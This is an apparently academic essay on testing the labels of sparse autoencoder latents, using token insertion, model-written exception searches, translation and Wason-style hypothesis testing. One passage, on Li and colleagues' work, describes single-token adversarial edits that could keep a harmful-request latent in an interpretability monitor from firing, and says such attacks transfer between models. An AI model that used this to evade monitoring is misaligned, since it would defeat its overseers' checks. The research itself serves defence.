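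### Inserting the top tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues ranked the tokens and phrases that activate it most and inserted some of them into texts from the Pile. There were eight ways of doing this:

- Four used three of the latent's top ten tokens, placing them at the start, scattering them through the text, putting them in place of random words, or adding them as a comma-separated list.
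- Two used phrases, either two pairs of tokens or one triple.
- Two inserted tokens together with the words that usually come before them.

They compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, again calculating Cohen's $d$. Each candidate's class is based on whichever of the eight methods had the largest effect. The last column totals the results for the 1,400 candidates from the 14 main configurations, counting a latent twice if it was selected using both reasoning collections.

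| Class | Cohen's $d$ after insertion | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues' main result is that between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each configuration are sensitive to inserted tokens. They give this range for all 22 configurations, but it matches only the 14 main ones. Among the others, the share ranges from 43%, for both Gemma 2 models, to 96%, for one of the alternative rankings.

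### What the 45% to 90% includes

The range includes small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random text with insertions activates the latent more strongly than a random text without them about 56% of the time. Excluding the weakly token-driven class lowers the range to 29–75%. The choice of model matters even more. For Gemma-2-2B, only three of 200 candidates had a large effect, and most of those that reacted at all did so weakly. The claim that a few words are enough to activate most "reasoning" latents fits Gemma 3 much better than Gemma 2.

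With 500 texts in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2, even when only the strongest of eight methods is counted. The probability is roughly 0.1% for one method and below 1% for the best of eight. Taking the maximum is also reasonable if the claim is that some lexical trigger exists, because one trigger is enough to contradict the label. However, it inflates the reported effect sizes.

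A more important problem is that Ma and colleagues compared texts containing the latent's top tokens with untouched texts, not with texts containing three unrelated words. In the one configuration for which they report the methods separately, inserting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for 69.7% of latents. Three stray words at the start make a passage odd, and some latents may respond to that oddness. Inserting random words of similar frequency would show how much of the effect comes from the particular tokens.

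For that same configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics texts, Ma and colleagues report that insertion raises activations to the level of real reasoning. This is roughly true of the means, which are 416.5 for untouched texts, 549.8 after insertion and 558.3 for reasoning. The corresponding medians are 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so insertion closes only about a third of the gap between medians. A few latents with very large activations probably dominate the means.

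### A language model looks for exceptions

In a second test, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, try to find exceptions for up to 20 context-dependent latents from each configuration. They gave it each latent's top tokens and several pieces of reasoning that strongly activate the latent, with the activation at each token. Gemini then proposed a description of what the latent detects.

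In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that fitted its description but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the latent. A text without reasoning counted as an exception if its highest activation was above half the latent's maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if its highest activation was below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three exceptions of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the latent was a genuine reasoning latent, based on everything it had found.

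None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations was judged genuine, and Gemini gave that verdict with high confidence for 236 of them. The other eight configurations add 126 latents, with the same result. Ma and colleagues publish the texts for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B on the general questions. These three are typical:

| Latent | Gemini's description | Text without reasoning that fires it | Paraphrase that silences it |
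|---|---|---|---|
| 4010 | The phrase "First, I need to" | Someone has to wipe a table covered in crumbs | Adding 7 marbles and 2 marbles, written as instructions |
| 13118 | Words for handling things one at a time, such as "separately" | Packing china plates and cups | Working out a length of time in two parts |
| 1148 | Formal words for organising, such as "categorize" and "break down" | A company safety manual | Splitting a big task into "smaller bits" |

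Latent 4010 is the clearest case. In Gemini's reported results, it has the same activation, about 677, on the sentence about the table as on passages of planning. It doesn't fire on the marble paraphrase, which keeps every step of the sum but drops the phrase "First, I need to". Both results fit a latent that represents this phrase rather than reasoning.

### Weak points in the second test

Some of the texts meant to contain no reasoning do contain it. In one text that fires latent 14872, the speaker has to work out whether the car's tyres are properly inflated, and plans to look up the recommended pressure and find out which tyre is low. This is ordinary practical reasoning, so a latent that represents reasoning should fire on it. Another text, for latent 6048, starts answering a question about interior design by listing what to consider, much as the texts in the reasoning collection do.

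Some of the paraphrases that are supposed to contain reasoning do not. One text that does not activate latent 491 is a single sentence about why background information helps AI systems understand what users want. It states a conclusion without any steps towards it, so a latent that does represent reasoning could be inactive on it too. Gemini both wrote the texts and judged the latents, and Ma and colleagues do not report having people check whether the texts contain reasoning.

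A search for exceptions may also rule out any slightly imprecise label. Suppose a latent responds as its label predicts to nine out of ten of Gemini's texts of each kind, an accuracy that very few labels reach. In ten rounds Gemini can write 50 texts of each kind, and the probability that it finds at least three exceptions of each kind is about 79%.

The speed of the searches is evidence against this explanation, however. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents and don't explain why the number isn't 248. For 115 of these, Gemini found three exceptions of each kind within two rounds. A latent that was right nine times out of ten would fail that quickly only about 0.5% of the time. So most of these latents were not close to being reasoning latents, at least by the standard of Gemini's texts. Three of the 153 searches used all ten rounds.

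The most useful addition would be a result for a latent whose label nobody disputes. Ma and colleagues did not run one through either test, so we can't tell how much of the zero out of 248 result comes from the latents and how much from the procedure. An Arabic script latent would be a poor choice for this check because inserting Arabic tokens into a text adds the concept itself. The code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet would be better, since its label has already held up in several written tests. It might still fail, because it also fires on `exit 1`, which is not a mistake.

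The first test may also have removed latents that really track reasoning. Reading "therefore" probably makes a model slightly more likely to expect an argument, so such a latent could show a small rise when the word appears. Only context-dependent latents reached the second test, so nobody looked for exceptions to the other 1,036 candidates in the main configurations, including the 255 that reacted only weakly to tokens.

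### What this means for Galichin and colleagues' latents

Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE for the DeepSeek model but chose candidates by their own ranking. They did not test the latents that Galichin and colleagues had selected, so their results make a word label more likely for those latents but don't settle the matter. Since Galichin and colleagues selected latents by their activity on particular words, I think the burden of proof is on the claim that these latents represent reasoning.

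Steering can improve a model's reasoning even if the latent represents only a word. If a latent represents the word "wait", amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then reconsider its answer because it has just written that word. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a search that keeps only latents that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks those by how well they control the model. Steering with them moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to correct ones, which raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

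Ma and colleagues ran a small steering study with three latents from Gemma-3-12B, steering at twice each latent's maximum activation. Accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems was 26.7% without steering, and 26.7%, 20.0% and 10.0% with it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the steering may have damaged the model's output.

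Ma and colleagues note that their evidence covers only single latents, chosen because they activated differently on two kinds of text, and they do not conclude that SAEs contain nothing about reasoning. A latent could respond to a mixture of cue words and reasoning, and information about reasoning could be spread over many latents or stored in a form that no single direction captures. They recommend treating such a difference in activation between texts as a hypothesis to test.

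### Changing one token by optimization

A near miss is a text that uses a concept's usual words without expressing the concept. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept nearly the whole text and searched for the single token that would change the latents most. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B on texts of 5 to 30 tokens, including news headlines, film reviews and harmful requests.

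The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, was originally a way to find prompts that make models produce harmful output. It uses the model's gradients to list 300 promising replacements for a token, tries a random batch, keeps the best, and repeats. Li and colleagues ran it separately for each token of a text, and once more to add a token at the end, then averaged the results. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the latents at the last token, where the model should have a summary of the sentence.

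The overlap between two texts is the proportion of their most active latents that they share. Replacing one token typically cut a text's overlap with its original version to between 20% and 30%. For example, replacing "Depot" in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" with "UITableView", a term from app programming, left an overlap of 23.8%. A change found by the search could also nearly double a text's overlap with an unrelated one. In one case, a change to a request about insider trading raised its overlap with a question about analogue watches from 28.7% to 57.9%.

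They also tried to switch individual latents on or off, choosing five for each task. They could switch over 60% of these latents, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. The search consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activations, probably because many of them never fire on any text.

The most useful result for testing a label comes from a control in which Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini replace one word with a synonym, 50 times per text, without any optimization. The overlap with the original text's most active latents fell to between 66% and 73%, so about 30% of them changed. But none of the individual latents they had chosen, which had the highest or lowest activations on the original text, switched on or off in any of the five combinations of model and SAE. The latents that changed were probably near the cut-off, which is also where paraphrases silenced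 latents in the TopK study of GPT-2.

The optimized changes show that a label can have exceptions, and the synonyms suggest that these are rare for strongly active latents. Two published latents in Gemma-2-9B illustrate the difference. One has "hurled", "fled" and "fell" among its top tokens. In its strongest example, a man who has been stabbed several times hurls a radio at a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" stopped the latent from activating on "hurled", although the sentence still reports the throw. If the label is taken literally, the latent should still have activated. But "stabbed Mesozoic times" is nonsense, and the search could try up to 1,000 replacements for each attack, so this failure matters little if the label is read as a description of ordinary text.

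Li and colleagues justify their method by assuming that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly. Small edits often change it more than that, which is why minimal pairs work. Changing "I" to "You", for example, was enough to remove the apology about the upset mother. Putting a programming term into a business headline changes what the headline is about, so some of the change in the latents may be correct.

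They also trained linear probes on the model's activations to check that the attack had not disrupted the model's own representations. The probes detected broad properties, such as whether a request is harmful or a headline is about business, and missed them at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the attack. Those broad properties therefore survived, but the activations may have lost other information that the silenced latents represent, so the language model may be partly responsible for the latents' silence, rather than the SAE alone.

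The results matter more when someone has a reason to hide what a text is about. If a monitor raises an alarm when a latent for harmful requests fires, people could search for a single token that stops the latent from firing. Attacks designed on one model also changed the set of active latents in another, though less strongly, so an attacker might not need access to the monitored model. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE latents may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing. They ran every attack on a single graphics processor and expect more computing power to make the attacks stronger.

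## Paraphrase, translation and change of script

Paraphrases and translations change the words but keep the concept, the reverse of a near miss. If a latent labelled "apologies" fires on "I upset your mother last night, and I am sorry", it should also fire when "I am sorry" is replaced with "I feel awful", and when the apology is in Spanish. A latent for the word "sorry" should not fire on either.

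The edit has to preserve everything the latent's activation should depend on if the label is correct. Otherwise, it is no evidence against the label if the latent doesn't fire. The edit also has to change what the activation should depend on if the rival label is correct, because if it doesn't, the latent should keep firing under either label.

### What each label implies

The table gives the expected response for four kinds of label. Shuffling puts the words of a text in random order. Transliteration writes the same words in another alphabet, so "спасибо", Russian for "thank you", becomes "spasibo".

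| Label | Synonyms | Shuffling | Translation | Transliteration | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word: "sorry" | silent | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Grammatical form: past tense | fires | fires | fires if the language marks past tense | fires | no prediction |
| Topic: cooking | fires | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Abstract concept: apologies | fires | no prediction | fires | fires | fires if it shows an apology |

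Mandarin verbs have no past-tense form, so translating "she walked home" into Mandarin removes the verb form that a past-tense latent should respond to. People may disagree about whether "sorry night your I upset mother" is still an apology, so that text can't show whether an "apology" label is correct. The last column applies only to models that accept images.

Labels for languages and scripts behave differently. Translating the Arabic recipe into Farsi changes only the language, and spelling it in Latin letters changes only the script.

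Tests that use translation or transliteration also depend on the model understanding the new text. A tester can check this by asking the model to translate the text into English. If it can't, the latent may be inactive only because the model doesn't understand the text.

### Making and checking the texts

A Spanish version of the pair about the upset mother might be "Anoche disgusté a tu madre, y lo siento" and "Anoche disgustaste a tu madre, y lo siento". The verb ending shows whether "I" or "you" upset her, so neither sentence needs a subject pronoun, which removes the rival label "sentences that begin with I". "Lo siento" works because, like "I am sorry", it can express either an apology or sympathy. "Te pido perdón" ("I ask your forgiveness") would not work because it would make the control an apology too.

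To check the translation, the tester asks someone who reads Spanish, and has seen neither the English text nor the label, to translate it back into English. If the apology is missing from this back-translation, the Spanish text is unusable. A translation program can also produce the back-translation, but it tends to hide clumsy Spanish by turning it into fluent English. It also helps to ask the reader whether the Spanish sounds natural, since odd phrasing could affect the activation too.

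Paraphrases in the same language also need a second reader, who gets them mixed with unrelated texts and marks the texts that contain the concept. This check would have helped in the study of reasoning latents, where at least one paraphrase that stopped a latent from activating had also removed the reasoning.

The tester also needs control texts in the same language, because a latent that fires on a Spanish apology may simply fire on Spanish. The control should match the Spanish apology as closely as an English control would match an English one, which is why the Spanish example is a pair.

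The last step is to remove any surface cue that could reveal the concept. Names, brands, web addresses and borrowed English words often survive translation unchanged, and a transliterated name still sounds the same. A tester can replace "San Francisco" with "a city in California", but must make the same replacement in the control.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known translation test is of latent 34M/31164353 in Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The latent still fired strongly, and in every example they show, it had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary.

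That ranking is good evidence because roughly 12 million latents in this dictionary are ever active, and the bridge latent's average was higher than that of any latent for Russian or Greek text in general, which would probably fire on most tokens of a sentence. The English words "Golden Gate" can't explain the result either, since the Russian article translates them.

Place names are harder to rule out as an explanation. The Vietnamese sentence contains "San Francisco" in Latin letters, and the Russian and Greek sentences spell it in their own alphabets. The Greek one also transliterates "Golden Gate". A latent for San Francisco could therefore fire on all three. Templeton and colleagues report that the bridge latent seems to activate weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

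The latent also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. A photograph usually contains no place names, so the names don't seem to be necessary for it to fire.

None of the translated sentences is about a different bridge, so they can't distinguish "Golden Gate Bridge" from "famous suspension bridges". The corpus examples are more informative, because essentially all of the strongest activations are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and similar bridges appear only among the weaker ones. Three more proposed texts, in Russian, would show whether the same is true outside English. The last column gives what the rival label, "famous suspension bridges", implies for each.

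| Russian text about | "Golden Gate Bridge" implies | Rival label |
|---|---|---|
| The Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland | silent, or much weaker | San Francisco: fires |
| The medieval Golden Gate in the Russian city of Vladimir | silent | the words "золотые ворота" ("golden gate"): fires |
| A red suspension bridge of 1937 at the mouth of a bay, with no names | fires | San Francisco place names: silent |

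New sentences would also help because the model may well have seen the Wikipedia articles during training. Templeton and colleagues call their test a "basic check" and leave further work on the question for later.

### Latents for a language

Translation can also be used to find latents. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, took 100 texts from a collection that has the same sentences in many languages, and used ten of the languages. The meaning stays the same across the ten versions, so a latent that is active on only one of them must respond to something about the language or its writing. For latent $s$ and language $L$, the score is

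$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the latent's average activation on the texts in $L$ and $\gamma_s^L$ is its average over the other nine languages. In most languages, one latent scored far higher than the rest. Latent 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, was highly active on Chinese and much less so on the other languages.

The score doesn't separate a language from its script. Korean, Thai and Arabic were each the only one of the ten languages written in its script, so a latent for Korean letters and a latent for the Korean language would both get high scores.

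A second experiment by Deng and colleagues partly separates them. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then compared latent activations on the noun alone and at the end of the sentence. The Korean latent was less active on a Korean noun after a Spanish beginning than on the same noun alone, so it doesn't depend only on the letters of the current word.

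The Spanish latent showed the reverse pattern. The Spanish beginning raised its activation on French and Korean nouns, more for French than for Korean, but not to the level of Spanish nouns. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only five sentences per language, but their direction is consistent with a latent that responds to both the word and the language around it.

The scores can also lead to a label that is too narrow. In six layers of Gemma-2-2B, the latent with the second-highest score for French was also among the top two for Spanish. A tester who labelled it "French" would find the mistake by trying a Spanish text.

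### The same language in Latin letters

To separate language from script, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, transliterated texts in 11 languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. They used a program that converts other scripts into Latin letters and, where possible, made versions with and without accents and other marks above the letters. The words and their order stayed the same.

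They looked for units that are selective for a language. A unit is either a neuron or an SAE latent. For each unit, they calculated the share of tokens on which it was active in each language, rescaled these shares so that they add up to 1, and took the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the rescaled share for language $k$. A latent that fires only on Hindi has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often in all 11 languages has an entropy of about 2.4. Units with low entropy count as selective. SAE latents also had to be active in at least 98% of the texts and on at least 10% of the tokens in some language.

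Verma and colleagues did this separately for the original and transliterated texts, then compared the resulting sets of units by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each set has 100 units and 20 are in both, the similarity is 20/180, or about 0.11.

That is roughly the overall figure for Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama-3-8B it was about 0.25, or 40 shared units out of 100. Shuffling the words within each sentence left a similarity of about 0.60, or 75 out of 100. The sets for transliterated text barely overlapped with those for English, so using Latin letters did not make the model treat Hindi as English. Even removing the accents from transliterated text changed most of the set.

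A latent labelled "Hindi" is therefore more likely to represent Hindi in its usual script. But Verma and colleagues compare sets of latents and don't follow any single latent from one script to the other. A latent can drop out of a set by firing on 9% of tokens instead of 11%, even though it still responds to the language.

#### Could the models read the text?

Verma and colleagues attribute the low overlap to a lasting property of how models process scripts, and not to a lack of training on transliterated text. Their evidence is that the larger models can translate such text into English. They measured the translations with BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference translation and is higher when the two are closer in meaning. These are some of the scores:

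| Language | Llama-3-8B, usual script | Llama-3-8B, Latin letters | Gemma-2-9B, usual script | Gemma-2-9B, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The argument works for Russian. For Korean, the models evidently understood little of the transliterated text, so we would expect different latents whether or not the latents depend on script. Llama-3.2-1B scored between 0.07 and 0.14 on seven of the nine languages with a non-Latin script. The overlap also more than doubled from the small Llama model to the larger one, which handles such text better. I think poor comprehension explains part of the gap and the Russian results are more reliable.

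The transliteration itself may be part of the cause. Urdu writers usually leave out short vowels, and a program that converts letters one by one can't restore them, so its output would look unlike the Urdu that people type in Latin letters.

Some evidence also suggests that models convert between scripts internally. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) describes earlier work in which middle layers briefly represented words in Latin letters before the model produced another script. This is consistent with the low overlap, because a model could use Latin forms while producing its output and still process transliterated input with different latents.

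#### Latents that these searches leave out

Both searches look for latents that are active on one language and not on others. Verma and colleagues' search would exclude a latent that activates on apologies in every language, both because its entropy would be high and because it would be inactive on most texts. Their results therefore give no estimate of how often latents for meanings stay active when the script changes.

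Verma and colleagues also tested what script-bound neurons do in Llama-3.2-1B, without using SAE latents. When they replaced the activations of neurons selected only for Hindi in its own script with averages from English text, the model often switched from Hindi to English. The same replacement for neurons selected in both scripts changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, by only about 5%.

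Their abstract describes generation as most sensitive to units that survive changes to the surface of a text. The experiment with shuffled words fits this description, since removing the surviving neurons usually did the most damage, but in the transliteration experiment the script-bound neurons mattered more.

### Grammar shared between languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, started from grammatical categories and found much more sharing. They used sentences in 23 languages in which linguists had marked each word's number, gender, tense and so on. For each category and language, they trained linear probes on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model built for those 23 languages. They then kept the 32 SAE latents that they estimated had the most influence on each probe.

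The lists for the same category in two languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured in the same way as Verma and colleagues' sets. At 50%, two lists of 32 share about 21 latents. Latent 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested how much the probes depend on the shared latents by removing those latents and measuring the probes again. In Llama-3-8B, removing every latent that was influential in at least two languages reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. A small group of latents therefore accounts for most of the information that the probes use across languages.

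The SAEs may make the model's representations look more shared across languages than they are. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on the Pile, which is mostly English, so a latent useful only for Finnish grammatical cases had little chance to form. They checked that the SAEs reconstruct other languages well, but an SAE could do this with latents it learned mainly from English.

A latent can influence a probe without firing every time the category is present. The probes use activations summed over a whole sentence, so the lists don't show which word activated a latent. Brinkmann and colleagues inspected the activations of some latents by hand and found that many made sense across languages, such as those that respond to plural nouns or past tense.

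They also found that two categories had, on average, 13.9% of their shared latents in common, but singular number and masculine gender had 40.6%. Many languages mark both with the same word or ending. A latent found with masculine words could therefore represent "singular", so a test for "masculine" needs masculine plurals and feminine singulars in each language.

Brinkmann and colleagues' other test used sentence pairs in English, French, German and Turkish, such as "The parents near the cars" and "The parent near the cars". "Cars" is plural in both, so a latent that responds only to the presence of a plural noun would not distinguish them. The researchers used these pairs for steering. Raising one shared latent was often enough to change the number, tense or gender in a translation, but for some categories it often was not. The right strength also varied by language.

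This doesn't conflict with the results on script, because Verma and colleagues selected latents tied to one language, while Brinkmann and colleagues selected latents connected to a grammatical category. A single Russian sentence can activate both kinds.

In LinguaLens, Jing and colleagues used different sets of pairs for Chinese and English and searched for latents separately for each phenomenon. Their results can show that the model has latents that separate the pairs in each language, but not that the same latents do so in both.

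A direct test would be to choose a latent using English pairs for, say, politeness, then score the same latent on Chinese politeness pairs. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend similar tests of whether, in each language, corresponding latents preserve a particular linguistic contrast and steering with them has the same effect. They consider it insufficient to show that two latents have similar directions or that a latent responds more strongly to one language.

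### When the activation falls but stays above zero

Many translations produce a weaker response instead of silence. To interpret it, the tester can compare the paired difference in the translation with the paired difference in the original:

$$T = \frac{a(s^+_{\text{new}}) - a(s^-_{\text{new}})}{a(s^+_{\text{old}}) - a(s^-_{\text{old}})}$$

$T$ is 1 if the whole difference remains and 0 if none of it does. The activations below are invented for three latents labeled "apologies".

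| Latent | English apology | English control | Spanish apology | Spanish control | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.18 |

All three latents have the same activation on the Spanish apology. Latent B activates just as strongly on the control, so none of its activation comes from the apology. Latent C responds a little to the apology but mostly to something else in the sentence. Latent A responds to apologies in Spanish, at half the strength.

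A drop like latent A's may come from the wording rather than the language. If an English paraphrase without "sorry" also gives about 6, the latent probably responds to both the concept and the English word. If English paraphrases stay near 12, the change of language is the more likely cause.

When translated pairs keep half of their activation difference on average, every pair may have kept half, or half of the pairs may have kept all of it and the rest lost it. The second pattern suggests that something specific separates the two groups, such as a name left untranslated in some of the texts. The tester can remove it and run the pairs again.

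Templeton and colleagues list several reasons why a latent may activate weakly, and some of them lead to different predictions here. If activation strength reflects how confident the model is that the concept is present, adding another Spanish sentence that makes the apology clearer should raise the activation. If overlapping directions interfere with each other, Spanish texts with no apology should also show small activations. If the label is slightly wrong, the strength should vary with some detail that the label leaves out.

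Another latent may partly replace latent A on the Spanish apologies, as the latent for "short" did with the latent for "starts with S". To find such a latent, the tester lists those that fire on the Spanish apologies but not on the Spanish controls or the English apologies. If the same latent appears in most pairs, it may represent apologies in Spanish. In that case, "apologies" is too broad a label for latent A, even though latent A fires in both languages.

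Latent A counts as firing on the Spanish apology at a threshold of 2 but not at 8, so the tester should report all four activations, not only whether the latent fired.

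## The risk of testing only the cases one expects

If a tester writes twenty apologies, some in English and some in Spanish, and a latent fires on all of them, the tester has learned that the latent rarely misses apologies like those, but not what else makes it fire. People who have just thought of a label tend to write texts that fit it, so all their tests can pass even when the label is wrong.

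### What each kind of test can reveal

Let $H$ be the texts that a label covers and $F$ the texts on which the latent fires. Each token, together with the words before it, counts as a separate text. A positive test uses a text from $H$, and a negative test uses one outside $H$.

| | The latent fires | The latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | As expected | Unexpected silence: the text is in $H$ but not in $F$ |
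| Negative test | Unexpected firing: the text is in $F$ but not in $H$ | As expected |

A positive test, in which the latent is expected to fire, can only reveal that it unexpectedly doesn't, while a negative test can only reveal that it fires when it was expected to stay inactive. Five of the six published prompts for the code error latent were positive tests, which is partly why several alternatives to that label remain untested.

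### Wason's three numbers

In the best-known demonstration of the problem, Wason (1960, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*) told 29 psychology students that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they felt highly confident.

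Wason's rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Many students first thought of something narrower, most often "numbers that go up by two". If $H$ is the sets that go up by two and $F$ is the sets that fit Wason's rule, all of $H$ lies inside $F$. One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All of them fitted, and she announced the wrong rule. Any other set from $H$ would also have fitted, so more tests of this kind could not have shown her the mistake.

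A student who got the rule right on her first attempt also began with sets that fitted her idea. Her third set, 2, 6, 10, goes up by four and still fitted the rule, so the rule could not be "up by two".

Only six students gave the right rule first. Another 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The six tried an average of 8.0 sets before announcing a rule, while the 22 who began with a wrong rule tried 3.7. In 18 of those 22 cases, the announced rule included the student's reason for choosing the first set. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time.

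A "no" from Wason did not necessarily help. The set 6, 4, 2 breaks both his rule and the student's rule that the numbers go up by two, so the answer is consistent with either. Only a set that Wason's rule includes and the student's excludes, such as 2, 6, 10, can eliminate the student's rule. Likewise, if a latent labelled "apologies" doesn't fire on a weather forecast, that doesn't show whether the label is too narrow. Firing on "We are sorry to hear about your accident", which expresses sympathy, would show that it is.

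Wason also thought that a person could do this without having another rule in mind. They can take a set that fits, change it until their own rule no longer covers it, and ask whether it still fits. A tester can make near misses in the same way, by editing a text that activates the latent until the label no longer describes it.

### When positive tests are the better choice

Wason designed the task so that positive tests would mislead. Klayman and Ha (1987) replied in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that it is often sensible to prefer positive tests, because Wason's arrangement is only one of five ways in which $H$ and $F$ can relate. The examples below are for a latent labelled "apologies".

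| What the latent responds to | Relation | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any expression of regret, including sympathy | $H$ lies inside $F$ | never fail | can fail |
| Apologies from companies to customers | $F$ lies inside $H$ | can fail | never fail |
| The word "sorry" | The two overlap | can fail | can fail |
| Thanks | No text in common | always fail | can fail |
| Apologies | $H$ and $F$ are the same | never fail | never fail |

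Klayman and Ha call a text in $H$ but outside $F$ a "false positive", because the hypothesis wrongly includes it. Papers on SAEs use the same term for the opposite case, an unexpected firing on a text outside $H$.

Positive tests do catch labels that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labelled as instructions for web development. Texts written from that label did not activate the latent at all. Texts written from a narrower label, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated it very strongly. The texts from the narrower label were positive tests too, so they can't show whether the latent also fires on code in other languages.

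Klayman and Ha's argument rests on a short calculation. Let $h$ be the share of all tokens that the label covers, and $f$ the share on which the latent fires. Let $p_+$ be the probability that a random positive test fails, and $p_-$ the same for a random negative test. The latent's firings consist of those that the label covers and those that it doesn't:

$$f = h(1-p_+) + (1-h)\,p_-$$

Solving for $p_+$ gives

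$$p_+ = 1 - \frac{f}{h} + p_-\,\frac{1-h}{h}$$

If the label is about the right size, then $f = h$ and the first two terms cancel, leaving $p_-$ multiplied by $(1-h)/h$, a factor that is large when the concept is rare. Suppose the label covers one token in 1,000, the latent fires on one token in 1,000, and half of its firings fall inside the label. A random positive test then fails half the time, while a random negative test fails about once in 2,000.

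Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of texts will probably contain neither, so it can't show that the label "Socrates" leaves out half of what the latent fires on.

The calculation is an argument against random negative tests, but not against near misses, which testers choose because they might disprove the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha also distinguish choosing a case outside the hypothesis from choosing the case most likely to prove it wrong.

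The choice of tests also depends on which mistake would be worse. For someone using a latent to detect harmful requests, the worse mistake is missing one, so positive tests matter more. Someone who concludes from a "deception" latent firing that the model is being deceptive needs negative tests, such as fiction, sarcasm and hypothetical questions.

### Labels written from the strongest activations

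In this calculation, positive tests have the advantage if the label covers at least as many tokens as the latent fires on, but fewer than half of all tokens. If the latent fires on more tokens than the label covers, the term $1 - f/h$ is negative and the advantage may disappear. This is often the case, because researchers write labels from the strongest activations and miss the weaker ones.

Templeton and colleagues illustrate their latents with examples from the 20 texts that activate each one most. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still describes the ten highest-activating sentences as the standard basis for a label. It required only one activating text per latent, so some labels are based on fewer than ten. A tester who writes prompts from the label will produce texts much like those examples. If all these prompts activate the latent strongly, the tester has mostly confirmed that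 the label fits the examples.

Positive tests drawn from only a small part of $H$ can miss cases where the latent is unexpectedly inactive, for the same reason. In a July 2024 follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers chose test texts without looking at the latents. Claude rated passages from a corpus for relevance to three labels from *Scaling Monosemanticity*: brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The labelled latents were inactive on most of the passages that Claude rated highly relevant.

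The passages are clear cases. One is about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing back through scar tissue, one is about ring roads and methods of digging tunnels, and one is from a documentary about Angkor Wat. The three latents still covered more passages than most latents in the dictionary, but for each label, other latents covered more. One of these other latents responds to the history of tourist attractions, and it fired on every passage that Claude rated at least 9 out of 10 for that label.

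Hand-written prompts for the "brain sciences" latent probably resemble the popular neuroscience books among its top examples more than they resemble a paper about scar tissue. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how reliably a latent fires on its concept, because texts about a concept are hard to generate without bias.

### The frequency check

A tester can find out whether a label is far too narrow without writing any prompts. Every firing that the label explains is on a token in $H$, so the share of firings that the label explains is at most

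$$\frac{h}{f}$$

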